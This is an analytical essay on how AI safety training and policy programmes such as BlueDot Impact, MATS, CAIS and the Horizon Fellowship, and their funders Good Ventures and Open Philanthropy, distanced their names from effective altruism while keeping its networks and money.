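In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a paper-reading group. Newcomers could not follow the discussion and stopped coming, and experienced members grew tired of explaining the basics. Richard Ngo offered to write a structured curriculum, and Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge organised a course around it. They tried it in early 2021 on ten people who led AI safety groups elsewhere, then opened it to anyone online that summer. Erwan expected about 50 applications and received more than 250. He accepted 168 people and found 28 facilitators.

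EA provided much of the course's audience and its teaching method. Erwan advertised through the mailing list and Slack workspace for EA groups, as well as AI safety mailing lists, and modelled the weekly discussions on EA's introductory fellowship. He claimed that one benefit of the course was that more people in EA now understood the risks from AI. Most participants were already considering a career in AI safety. The 83 people who completed the final survey put their chance of pursuing one at 57.5% before the course and 68% after it.

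The reading list had little to do with EA. Ngo spent the first few weeks on what artificial general intelligence might be and why its goals might conflict with ours, using a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and part of a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Later weeks covered technical proposals, such as training a system on human feedback, and finally AI governance. The course required no reading on the cost-effectiveness of charities and had no introduction to effective altruism to remove when it left EA Cambridge.

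Cambridge EA named "Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC" as the organiser of the course round that began in January 2022. According to BlueDot Impact, the team founded BlueDot in August 2022, about three months before FTX went bankrupt. In its founding announcement on the EA Forum, BlueDot Impact said it had created the new organisation "so that we could focus solely on the courses", which by then included one on alternative proteins, and promised that they would be "professional, scalable and high-quality". A team member wrote in the comments that he had started thinking about alternative names in the summer of 2021. Readers objected to "BlueDot" only because a biosecurity project already used it.

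BlueDot's founders did not hide their background in effective altruism. On 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022) introduced Erwan as the previous executive director of Effective Altruism Cambridge. He also discussed talent gaps in the EA community. Co-founder Jamie Bernardi later told BlueDot's story to alumni of his Cambridge college, describing Erwan's early courses as introductions to "some of the world's most pressing problems". 80,000 Hours had made that phrase familiar to effective altruists, but it would have meant nothing special to other readers.

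BlueDot Impact at first kept the course's title, advertising "AGI Safety Fundamentals: Alignment Course" for February to April 2023 and telling readers that the same team was running it under a new project. In June, while advertising its governance course, it announced that it had renamed the website "AI Safety Fundamentals" and would explain why in another post. The new title did not distance the course from EA, which the old one had never mentioned. Officials were beginning to use the term "AI safety" that summer, so it may have suited the policy professionals BlueDot hoped to attract, but this is a guess about its motives.

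After training 3,500 people, BlueDot Impact dropped the "Fundamentals" names and moved all its courses to one website under its own name. It explained that several websites were harder to maintain than one and that many students took courses in both AI safety and biosecurity. In 2025 it announced a new set of courses, including AGI Strategy, AI Governance and Technical AI Safety. It said the pace of AI progress was the reason, and cited OpenAI's o3, a model announced in December 2024, and more than 50 interviews with experts. "AGI" was now back in the main course's title, two years after BlueDot had removed the term from its website, which suggests that the organisation was not managing its image to a fixed plan.

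The course descriptions changed more than their titles did. The table compares the December 2021 call for facilitators with two later course pages: AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*, which advertised the October 2024 round, and BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, the page for the current main course.

| | December 2021 | October 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC | BlueDot Impact, "a non-profit based in the UK" | BlueDot, a "talent accelerator" |
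| EA | In the organiser's name | No mention | No mention, though 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving appear among alumni's employers |
| Existential risk | Only in the name of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative; the stated concern is "long-term risks" | No mention; the stated concern is "catastrophic risks from future AI systems" | No mention; the stated concern is "catastrophic harm" |
| Careers | News of relevant opportunities | Introductions to recruiters for those who want them | "A launchpad for your AI safety career" |

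BlueDot also changed whose names it used to give the course credibility. In 2021 the organisers told facilitators that Ngo had designed the alignment curriculum and worked at OpenAI. By 2024 they told applicants that they had designed it with experts at OpenAI and the University of Cambridge. The current page quotes public figures who discuss the power or dangers of AI but don't mention the course, including Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and David Sacks, a Trump adviser and harsh critic of effective altruism.

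BlueDot did no marketing before 2023 and relied on word of mouth, so leaving EA Cambridge probably made little immediate difference to who heard about its courses. People still had to know someone who had taken one or belong to a group that recommended them, and many of those groups were EA groups. For newcomers without such contacts, advertising was a more important change than leaving EA Cambridge.

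BlueDot Impact reports in *About us* that it has trained more than 10,000 people and has 20 staff, most of them in San Francisco and London. It plans to grow to 50 staff within a year. It has raised $71 million, including $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025. Unless it raised a great deal in its first two years, more than half of the total has come since the end of 2025. Open Philanthropy has been one of its funders. BlueDot now also awards grants, $12.6 million so far, to people who are changing careers or starting projects. A newcomer can therefore go from a first reading to a funded project without leaving BlueDot, whereas in 2021 she would have had to apply to an EA-linked funder.

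BlueDot Impact is also selective, rejecting more than half of the applications to AGI Strategy. Applicants need no particular background, but they have to convince BlueDot that they intend to act on what they learn. BlueDot describes one typical student on its technical course as someone who has already engaged seriously with AI through AGI Strategy, a university group or her own deep reading. It still chooses people partly for their commitment, as an EA group would, but the commitment is now to a problem.

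### MATS

MATS began in late 2021 as a trial run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, under the name ML Alignment Theory Scholars program ("ML" stands for machine learning). Its only mentor was Evan Hubinger, a researcher who had also facilitated a group in the first Cambridge course. According to the initiative's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, the aim was to get more people working on alignment theory, the study of how to give an AI system the goals its makers intend. For the last part of the trial, Hubinger picked earlier research, mostly posts from the Alignment Forum, a research site run by the team behind LessWrong. Each participant explained one piece and developed it further.

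The second round took place in Berkeley in the summer of 2022 and had several mentors. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative asked applicants to answer questions specific to the mentors they wanted. It also wanted them to understand the field as well as someone who had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course run by an EA group in England.

On 8 October 2022, a month before FTX failed, *SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022) still advertised the winter programme under the Stanford initiative's name. A year later the organisers advertised their next winter programme as "MATS, formerly SERI MATS". They had also added an ampersand to the full name, making it "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", which left room for research other than theory. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith went on to lead MATS as an independent organisation.

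Open Philanthropy's grants point to a simpler explanation for the change of name than FTX, though FTX may have encouraged it. By 2023, the Stanford label no longer described much about MATS, which taught in Berkeley and London, drew its mentors from many organisations and received its money through other charities. Even at the beginning, the money did not go to Stanford. Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for the trial and $1,008,127 for the second cohort to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the administrative charity that now also holds money for some student groups. For the third cohort, it recommended $2,047,268 to the same charity, $1,538,000 to AI Safety Support, another nonprofit, and $245,000 to the company Conjecture for an extension in London.

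Open Philanthropy, the main early funder of MATS, recommended two grants for the programme's fourth cohort, of $428,942 and $1,240,840, which brought its total for the first four cohorts to about $6.7 million. The larger grant came from its budget for building a community of people focused on global catastrophic risks and the smaller from its budget for risks from AI, so it treated MATS both as a research programme and as a way to enlarge that community.

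MATS differed most from an EA group in how it chose people. An organiser who selects by engagement notices who comes back every week, does the optional reading and agrees that the problem is urgent. This favours motivated people, but also those who enjoy the company or are quick to adopt a group's opinions. The former president of Columbia's EA group had used roughly this method to decide which students to encourage.

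Mentors at MATS spend months supervising the applicants they pick, so they want to know whether an applicant can do the work. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor who studies the internal workings of neural networks, has asked applicants to spend up to 20 hours on a small research problem and send him what they found. A physicist who has never met an effective altruist is judged on the same task as a student who has attended EA events for two years.

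But a research task favours people who have read LessWrong for years, because they have a better idea of which problems a mentor finds interesting and which approaches have already failed. That advantage was probably greatest in the early rounds, when much of the relevant research existed only as forum posts. The Cambridge course reduced it by letting outsiders cover the essential reading in eight weeks. MATS started testing for skill but has also continued to look for strong motivation to work on AI safety.

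MATS has since broadened into a general research fellowship that covers governance and security as well as technical work. MATS said its summer 2026 round would be its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Its website lists Dewi Erwan, the head of BlueDot, as a mentor whose focus is attracting talented people to AI safety. His page has a heading for his h-index, a measure based on how often other researchers cite someone's papers. The two programmes now share people as well as a reading list, and neither carries EA's name.

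### The Center for AI Safety

Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in 2022, and it never had an EA name. Zhang had helped start MATS at Stanford. Hendrycks had just finished a doctorate in machine learning at Berkeley, where he led the creation of MMLU, a knowledge test that AI companies used for years to compare their language models. In a 2023 Boston Globe profile, he credited 80,000 Hours with steering him towards AI safety but denied being an EA advocate.

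His preferred term was "ML safety". In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a paper from September 2021, Hendrycks and co-authors at Google, OpenAI and Berkeley divided the subject into four areas:

- **Robustness:** A system should keep working when conditions are unusual or someone is trying to make it fail.
- **Monitoring:** People should be able to detect when a system is malfunctioning, has hidden abilities or has met something it was not trained for.
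- **Alignment:** A system should pursue the objectives that people want it to pursue.
- **Systemic safety:** Researchers should reduce dangers in the surroundings in which people use AI, for instance by using machine learning to defend computer networks.

Many researchers already worked on the first two areas without any connection to EA. A doctoral student could write a paper on detecting unusual inputs, submit it to a leading conference and build a normal academic career, whatever she thought about superintelligence. Robustness also matters to companies that make driverless cars. But a paper can belong to ML safety in this sense and do little to prevent a catastrophe.

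Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside explained the approach to readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum in May 2022, in a series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They thought that people worried about AI catastrophe needed to understand how machine-learning research makes progress and to draw on its precedents. One post introduced the field's conferences, incentives and habits to outsiders. The reason they gave, six months before FTX collapsed, was that the larger research community could help to solve the problem.

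That summer CAIS ran ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week online programme that paid undergraduates $4,500 to study machine learning and then its safety problems. Hendrycks also published his lectures as a free course, *Introduction to ML Safety*. Students began with methods from safety engineering, such as analysing accidents in complex systems, then worked through the four areas and ended with lectures on existential risk. Unlike members of an EA group, they could therefore learn most of the technical material before deciding what they thought of the argument about humanity's future.

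CAIS used academic language but still depended on EA-linked money. In October 2023, lawyers for the bankrupt FTX told a court that the company had paid CAIS $6.5 million between May and September 2022, and asked for CAIS's records. Open Philanthropy recommended about $5 million for CAIS in November 2022, the month FTX failed, and several million more the following year. Many openly EA organisations had the same two large donors, and FTX's collapse left CAIS more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

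CAIS became widely known on 30 May 2023, when it published a 22-word statement. The signatories declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. The first two names were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic came next. More than 350 researchers, executives and engineers had signed when the New York Times reported it that day.

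CAIS said that many experts found it hard to voice their concerns about the most severe risks, and that a short statement would show how many of them shared those concerns. Hendrycks told the Times that people wrongly believed only a handful of "doomers" were worried. He had kept the text short because a long list of proposed policies would have diluted the message. Much of the argument over the open letter that March had been about the pause it called for, whereas the May statement proposed no policy for critics to dispute.

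He did not mention EA's reputation as a reason for choosing these signatories, and a warning from the scientists who had made AI possible would have impressed officials in any year. But the choice also helped an organisation with EA-linked funding six months after FTX collapsed. A reporter who wanted to dismiss the fear of extinction as the hobby of a few billionaires and philosophers now had to explain why Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely, shared it. Within a day Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said his government was looking at the matter carefully. In September von der Leyen read the statement aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament.

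CAIS later turned its course into a textbook for a broader audience, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), accompanied by a free online course taught in small groups. The title leaves out "ML" and "existential risk" but includes "ethics", despite the friction between AI ethics and AI safety.

### Old content in new packaging

The obvious objection is that the programmes changed their branding but not their content, so someone who signs up for a professional course or a research fellowship enters, without being told, a network that effective altruists built and largely paid for. Timnit Gebru made a broader form of this complaint in 2022, when she treated AI safety itself as a product of effective altruism.

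The weakest part of the objection is the claim that these programmes hide what they believe. CAIS used the word "extinction" in its most widely reported statement. BlueDot told applicants on the 2024 page for its alignment course that the course would not cover "all possible AI risks and ethical concerns" and would concentrate on catastrophic risks. The curriculum was also public, so anyone who did not want to work on such risks could find out before applying.

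Some critics accepted that CAIS was open about its views but objected to the views themselves. On the fast.ai website, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan responded to the statement by asking whether avoiding extinction from AI was an urgent priority. They argued that the greatest dangers of a technology usually come from the people who control it and use it to gain wealth and power, and the heads of three AI companies had just signed the statement. Hendrycks had already written, on the day of the statement's release, that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks also needed attention and that societies can manage several risks at once. This answers the charge that extinction crowds out other concerns, but not the charge that company leaders gain from being seen as the people to consult about extinction risk.

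BlueDot is harder to defend on affiliation. In its official history, BlueDot begins in 2021 as "reading groups at the University of Cambridge" and launches its first AI safety course in 2022. The history omits EA Cambridge and the online course that EA Cambridge ran for 168 people in 2021. At EAGxVirtual 2024, an online EA conference, BlueDot Impact had an exhibitor's page in the category "Effective Altruism Infrastructure". The conference organisers may have chosen the category, but attendees could see a connection that applicants to that autumn's alignment course could not see on the course page. The same page described BlueDot as "entirely philanthropically funded", without naming a donor.

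Even an applicant who isn't suspicious of BlueDot might want to know about its connection to EA Cambridge. If the people who write the readings, run the discussions, award the grants and hire the graduates mostly know one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025), an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, BlueDot's first employee discussed the related problems of elitism, exclusion and echo chambers in AI safety and how BlueDot tries to reduce them. Recruiting teachers, lawyers and engineers from outside the old circles should help. Mentioning EA Cambridge in the official history should help too, and would reveal little, since the founding announcement is still on the EA Forum.

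## The Horizon Fellowship: recruiting for policy posts without a movement's name

Many Washington offices hesitate to hire people without government experience, which makes it hard for someone who has just finished a course on AI governance to get a first policy job there. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, trains people who know about AI, biotechnology or other new technologies, helps them find a place in a federal agency, congressional office or think tank, and pays them while they work there. Its name mentions neither AI safety nor effective altruism, but the fellowship began under the name of the largest EA-linked funder of AI safety. In October 2023, Politico reported on that connection in a story about who was writing America's AI policy.

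### Open Philanthropy's fellowship

Open Philanthropy advertised the programme in 2021 as the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. The EA Forum announcement, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, said openly that the funder wanted more people working where US policy met its "longtermism-motivated work", meaning work that gives great weight to people who will live in the distant future. Applicants needed some relevant expertise, an aptitude for policy and "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". They had to explain in up to 200 words how their plans fitted the funder's goals. Open Philanthropy expected some fellows to work later for technology companies or EA organisations, and hoped they would become "translators" between EA and other communities.

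Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists 15 fellows in the first cohort. Five went to government posts in Senator Martin Heinrich's office, a Senate subcommittee, the Defense Department, the health department and the federal cybersecurity agency. The other ten went to think tanks and similar nonprofits, including the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment. The cohort cost $2,869,940, which paid for running the programme and for grants to fellows and some of their hosts.

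Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, ran the fellowship. He had spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI and then studied the AI workforce at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown think tank that got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he explained that he had no experience running a nonprofit and no charity of his own, so Open Philanthropy agreed to house the project on a trial basis. The plan "was always to launch a separate organization", with Open Philanthropy as one donor among several.

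He gave this account in November 2023, when he had good reason to play down any worry about appearances. But it fits the dates, since Horizon was already receiving grants in 2022. Open Philanthropy also had few people who could run such a programme. Horizon was probably spun out for convenience, and the decision may have had nothing to do with FTX.

### Training, matching and placement

Fellows begin with about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online. They learn who makes policy and how to write for policymakers, and hear from people who have worked in government for years. They then talk to offices that might host them. If a fellow and an office choose each other, the fellow works there full-time for one or two years. Fellows can switch hosts after the first year, for instance from a think tank to Congress. Horizon pays the salary, but the host supervises and directs the work.

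Zwetsloot traced the idea to his time recruiting for CSET. People who understood the technology often had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire, so it was easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. When Schneider asked him in *Doing Big Things in Policy* what Horizon is, he said it "builds pipelines into public service for people working on emerging tech", a description that a senator's chief of staff could agree with without having any opinion about extinction.

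### Politico's investigation

In October 2023, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Days later, Lazzaro (2023) summarised its findings in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young each had a fellow. They were the three main allies of Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, who was leading Congress's inquiry into AI regulation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had helped to unveil plans for licensing AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two committees involved in drafting AI rules.

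The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or federal agencies. Critics quoted by Politico still called it a conflict of interest, partly because Open Philanthropy had ties to AI companies. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

Anyone can check grants, placements and previous jobs, but Politico inferred the fellows' aims. It described them as closely tied to "a powerful influence network" that was pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks, and reported critics' fears that this would divert Congress from more immediate rules on technology companies. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile summary in the right-wing magazine The New American, says the AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that Open Philanthropy wanted licensing because it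 would entrench the large companies in its network.

Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", but her evidence was only who paid the fellows and where they worked. Showing that a fellow served the funder instead of the senator would require something like a memo, an instruction or a clause in a bill that the senator's other staff could not explain, and she offered nothing of that kind.

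The inference still had some basis. Open Philanthropy had listed drafting legislation among the duties of congressional fellows in 2021, and a funder that picks people who already share its concerns does not need to give them orders. If a senator asks a new adviser which of ten AI problems deserves a hearing, an adviser who has spent years thinking about catastrophic risk will probably give a different answer from one who has studied discrimination in hiring software, and both may be sincere.

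### The replies

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that the funder and Horizon were separate. Horizon's staff had first run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. Levine denied that the funder had a say in screening, training or placing fellows.

Zwetsloot made a similar case to the Chronicle. He described the relationship as hands-off from the beginning and said that Horizon took no policy positions and let fellows and hosts set the agenda. Its policy was to refuse money from donors who seemed to want specific policy outcomes. Some fellows who had worked at AI companies, he said, were quite critical of them because of what they had seen there. He also gave examples of fellows' work that had little to do with superintelligence, such as auditing AI tools for equity, studying technology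 infrastructure in Africa, and helping to run the government's programme of free Covid tests and masks.

These replies are stronger for the fellows Horizon chose as an independent organisation than for the 2022 cohort. In 2021 Open Philanthropy advertised the fellowship under its own name, asked applicants to share its priorities, and kept a formal say in whether a fellow's placement could be renewed. Zwetsloot may well have run the selection without interference, but the funder's priorities were among the criteria. Horizon now says it does not screen applicants for ideological alignment. If so, the fellowship dropped its most contentious entry requirement as well as its old name.

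Horizon takes no positions, but that does not fully answer the worry about selection, because it decides whom to train, and its choice of where to advertise affects who applies. Settling the matter would require comparing the views of applicants, fellows and rejected candidates, and nobody has published such a comparison.

### What was already public

The programme's funder had advertised it on the open web, so "covertly" was a poor description. Before Politico's article, readers could have found both the EA Forum post asking for longtermist alignment and Open Philanthropy's page on the fellowship. The grant record lists each fellow and host in the first cohort, including Heinrich's office, and gives an award date of January 2022 but no publication date. The old fellowship page, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, is still online at Coefficient Giving, with a note that it was published under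 the funder's former name, Open Philanthropy.

But people had to look for all of this. A lobbyist who met an "Open Philanthropy fellow" in a Senate office in 2022 would have learned from the title who was paying. If he met a "Horizon fellow" a year later, he would have had to ask, or look up the institute and then its donors.

Neutral names are normal in Washington. The 2021 announcement cited several existing fellowships as models, among them TechCongress, whose name identifies no donor, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellowship, whose name does. Horizon also had an honest reason to choose a name of its own, since it meant to raise money from other people. The name probably widened recruitment too, because an engineer with no interest in longtermism might skip a programme that asked for it. A Republican office might likewise find it easier to take a fellow from an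 institute for public service than from a foundation with known causes. (Nobody has measured either effect.)

The risk is that a reporter who traces the money can present each connection as a discovery, even if the funder published it two years earlier, and readers will reasonably wonder why they had not heard of it. The organisation can point to a grants database, but that is a weaker defence than having disclosed the connection on its front page. Fellows can be affected too, since someone who joined to distribute Covid tests may find herself in an article about billionaires and fears of an apocalypse.

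An openly EA name would have spared Horizon the charge of concealment, but not the objections to its funder's influence that Politico's sources also raised. An easier remedy is to name the main donors wherever the fellowship is described, including in fellows' biographies. Horizon would then lose some applicants who dislike the donors, though those applicants might prefer to know who funds it.

### Donors and renewed scrutiny

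Zwetsloot told the Chronicle in 2023 that Horizon had to raise money from a wide range of sources. Its other supporters already included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave the most, $11.8 million in 2023. National Philanthropic Trust gave $7.5 million in 2024 and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $6.5 million in 2022.

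Those last two run donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends gifts through a charity. The charity's filings name the recipient but not the donor, so they do not show who gave about 46% of the money. It may have come from people with no connection to EA, which would support Horizon's claim to have a broad base, or some of it may have come from Moskovitz and Tuna. Having more donors was a sensible answer to Politico, but outsiders cannot tell from these records how independent Horizon has become of Good Ventures.

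The Washington Examiner renewed the scrutiny in the second half of 2025 with *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. By then Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others at the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also taken fellows. The Examiner's concern was export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. Horizon's profiles described one fellow "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another researching them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying top chips.

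The profiles are better evidence than the fact that fellows were paid and placed in offices, because they show what two fellows worked on. They do not show that either was following a donor's wishes, since many national security hawks want the same export controls. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether its fellow had shaped the bill. The newspaper also quoted a source close to Horizon who said that fellows disagreed about export controls and EA, and it noted that some had published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI. It wrongly described Open Philanthropy's $2.9 million as seed funding for Horizon, when the money had paid for the 2022 cohort.

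The suspected motive had changed since 2023. Raji had feared rules that would favour the biggest AI companies, whereas the Examiner was worried about restrictions on where Nvidia could sell its chips. The Examiner also quoted Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who objected to the AI industry placing its staff in Congress. But the Examiner's own example does not fit that objection well, because the chip restrictions limit the industry's sales. Critics could use the same grants to support either suspicion, and they were still arguing from such connections in the network maps of 2026.

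Horizon replied much as it had in 2023, saying that it took no policy positions, that hosts directed the fellows' work, and that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum". Its basic arrangement of training, matching and paid placement had not changed.

### The fellowship in 2026

By 2025 the fellowship had more than 85 fellows and alumni, up from 15 in the first cohort. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, found that every fellow so far had secured a placement and that all who had finished were still in policy or public service. These numbers do not show how many fellows would have found such work anyway, but all those Founders Pledge interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service.

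Pay has risen since 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000. Zwetsloot said he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. For the 2027 cohort, Opportunity Desk (2026) lists $130,000 for fellows, $78,000 for junior fellows and at least $190,000 for a senior grade, plus stipends. The senior salary is hard to reconcile with Zwetsloot's reasoning unless those fellows are heading for senior posts.

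Horizon has also added a part-time online programme that runs from September to May. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) recommends it to professionals who need support changing careers, academics who want to do policy projects alongside their research, and experienced policy staff newly interested in AI.

Horizon kept recruiting from the EA and rationalist communities. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?* advertised the fellowship on LessWrong, and in 2025 EA's opportunities board listed it under "AI safety & policy". Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) presented the same fellowship to students as a way to start a career in public service.

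## Funders: Good Ventures, the rationalists and the renaming of Open Philanthropy

Good Ventures paid for the first cohort of the Horizon fellowship. Through Open Philanthropy it also supported MATS, CAIS and many student groups. In June 2024 the foundation stopped funding a small part of the work it had backed, including projects run by rationalists, and its co-founder Dustin Moskovitz defended the decision in a long argument on the EA Forum. He was pulling away from the rationalists more than from EA. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, saying that it now worked with many other donors.

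### How the money moves

Good Ventures had $7.94 billion in assets and $377 million in expenses in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of tax filings. Good Ventures said on its website that it employed no full-time staff and relied on research by its partners, Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Much of its giving is unrelated to AI. The OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles* report that the foundation provided $203.4 million for international development in 2024.

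AI safety programmes applied to Open Philanthropy for funding. If its staff were convinced after investigating, they recommended a grant, which Good Ventures then approved and paid. For years the approval was close to a formality. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, wrote that Good Ventures had rejected almost none of the recommendations. Applicants had to persuade Open Philanthropy's specialists and could usually ignore Moskovitz's opinion of the project.

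This began to change before June 2024. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, told readers that Moskovitz and Tuna were taking a closer interest, and that some decisions that staff had recently been making alone would now reflect the couple's views. He reminded them that Open Philanthropy only recommended grants and did not control the money.

One donor's worries matter more when no other donor of similar size can step in. If Good Ventures no longer wants to be associated with a community, the website a newcomer reads, the workshop she hopes to attend and the fellowship she applies for may all lose the same backer. Programmes may also try to guess what the donor dislikes and look conventional to be safe, so a programme could drop a label without anyone at Good Ventures asking it to. The June 2024 decision cannot explain the names of BlueDot, MATS or CAIS, though, because all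 three had already chosen them.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In its June 2024 statement, Good Ventures said it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It would also stop expanding into new causes by default. It said that rapid growth had "stretched us too thin" and that its leaders wanted fewer strategies, ones they believed in more and had time to follow. Good Ventures took responsibility for the decision, saying Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it, and told grantees that it did not reflect on the value of their work.

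Five per cent of Good Ventures' 2024 expenses would be about $19 million, a very large sum for most of the organisations that might lose it. The foundation did not list the sub-causes or mention reputation.

Some of the losses had nothing to do with rationalists. Rethink Priorities lost the donor behind much of its recent research on shrimp, insects and wild animals, according to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a discussion on the EA Forum. When Berger shared the announcement there, he also said that his staff had wanted to explore research on "digital minds", or whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration, but that Good Ventures did not plan to fund it.

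For the rationalists, the best evidence is what Moskovitz wrote to Habryka in the comments under Berger's post. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", he told him, even if supporting it seemed likely to do good on balance. Habryka cited an email he had received and concluded that Lightcone's work on AI safety was not of a kind that Open Philanthropy could now support. (Moskovitz has since deleted his account, so his comments appear under "anonymous", but the replies make clear which ones are his.)

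Habryka later published a much longer list on LessWrong of people and organisations that he believed could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money. It included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and several organisations that teach reasoning skills: the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), Epistea in Prague, and SPARC and FABRIC, which run camps for gifted teenagers. The list is weaker evidence than the exchange with Moskovitz because Habryka labelled his comment partly speculative and was unsure about some names. He also acknowledged that the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, had itself mostly avoided the money because of conflicts of interest.

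| Work | Evidence of the exit | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone and LessWrong | Moskovitz's comments and the email Habryka cited | An appeal to readers; both still operate |
| Rationalist workshops and camps | Habryka's list | CFAR announced new workshops in 2025 |
| Digital minds | Berger's post | Good Ventures became open to it in October 2025 |
| Some right-of-centre AI policy work | A statement by Open Philanthropy's head of AI policy grants | Other donors; Good Ventures became open to more of it in October 2025 |
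| Insects and other invertebrates, wild animals | Rethink Priorities' losses | The Navigation Fund committed to Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026; other projects had no secure funding |

### Moskovitz's reasons

Habryka suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna cared strongly about avoiding anything that might hurt their public reputation, or that was "weird" in ways that could harm them otherwise. Moskovitz at first replied that this was basically right, but that EA was harmed too. Research on digital minds, for instance, might lead people to think that fears about AI depended on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when a catastrophe could happen in many other ways.

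He soon withdrew his agreement. Readers had taken him to mean only public relations, but he had understood Habryka's phrase to cover other burdens as well. He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital". For example, he was anxious about retribution for his political work in the United States, but was willing to bear that because he believed in the work. He also gave the example of insect welfare. After thinking about it for a long time, he was still not convinced that it deserved money that could help chickens, cows or pigs, and he preferred to let someone who felt strongly about it take over.

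Moskovitz also felt morally responsible for what his money funded. He did not want to learn that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He would presumably mind this even if no journalist found out, so he was not concerned only about his reputation.

Some commenters suggested that Moskovitz give a large endowment to an independent organisation and let it make the controversial grants. He had once proposed this himself, but his team had told him that critics would still hold him responsible. As an example, he said that many people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but in 2019 he and Tuna had funded a group for unrelated work, and the group later supported Boudin. A public statement explaining this had helped only a little.

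Moskovitz objected to how rationalists practiced what they call decoupling, or judging a claim separately from the speaker's other opinions. He thought the community had turned this into a purity test, and that it welcomed people with extreme opinions as long as they were right about at least one unpopular thing. Habryka answered that rationalists were very selective about whom they respected, and only refused to dismiss a person on one subject because of their views on another.

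The dispute was especially heated because of Manifest, a forecasting conference that had just taken place at Lighthaven, Lightcone's campus in Berkeley. Critics objected to speakers and guests with racist views. One commenter thought it unfair to blame the rationalists, since Manifest was about as much an EA event as a rationalist one. The conference probably added to Moskovitz's frustration, but his break with Lightcone had started earlier. Open Philanthropy had already stopped funding all of Lightcone's work except LessWrong.

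Moskovitz said that he had first tried to deal with the problem grant by grant. This failed because he could not predict from a proposal which grants he would regret, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the choice to its staff. He accepted that a broader cut would also defund some valuable work.

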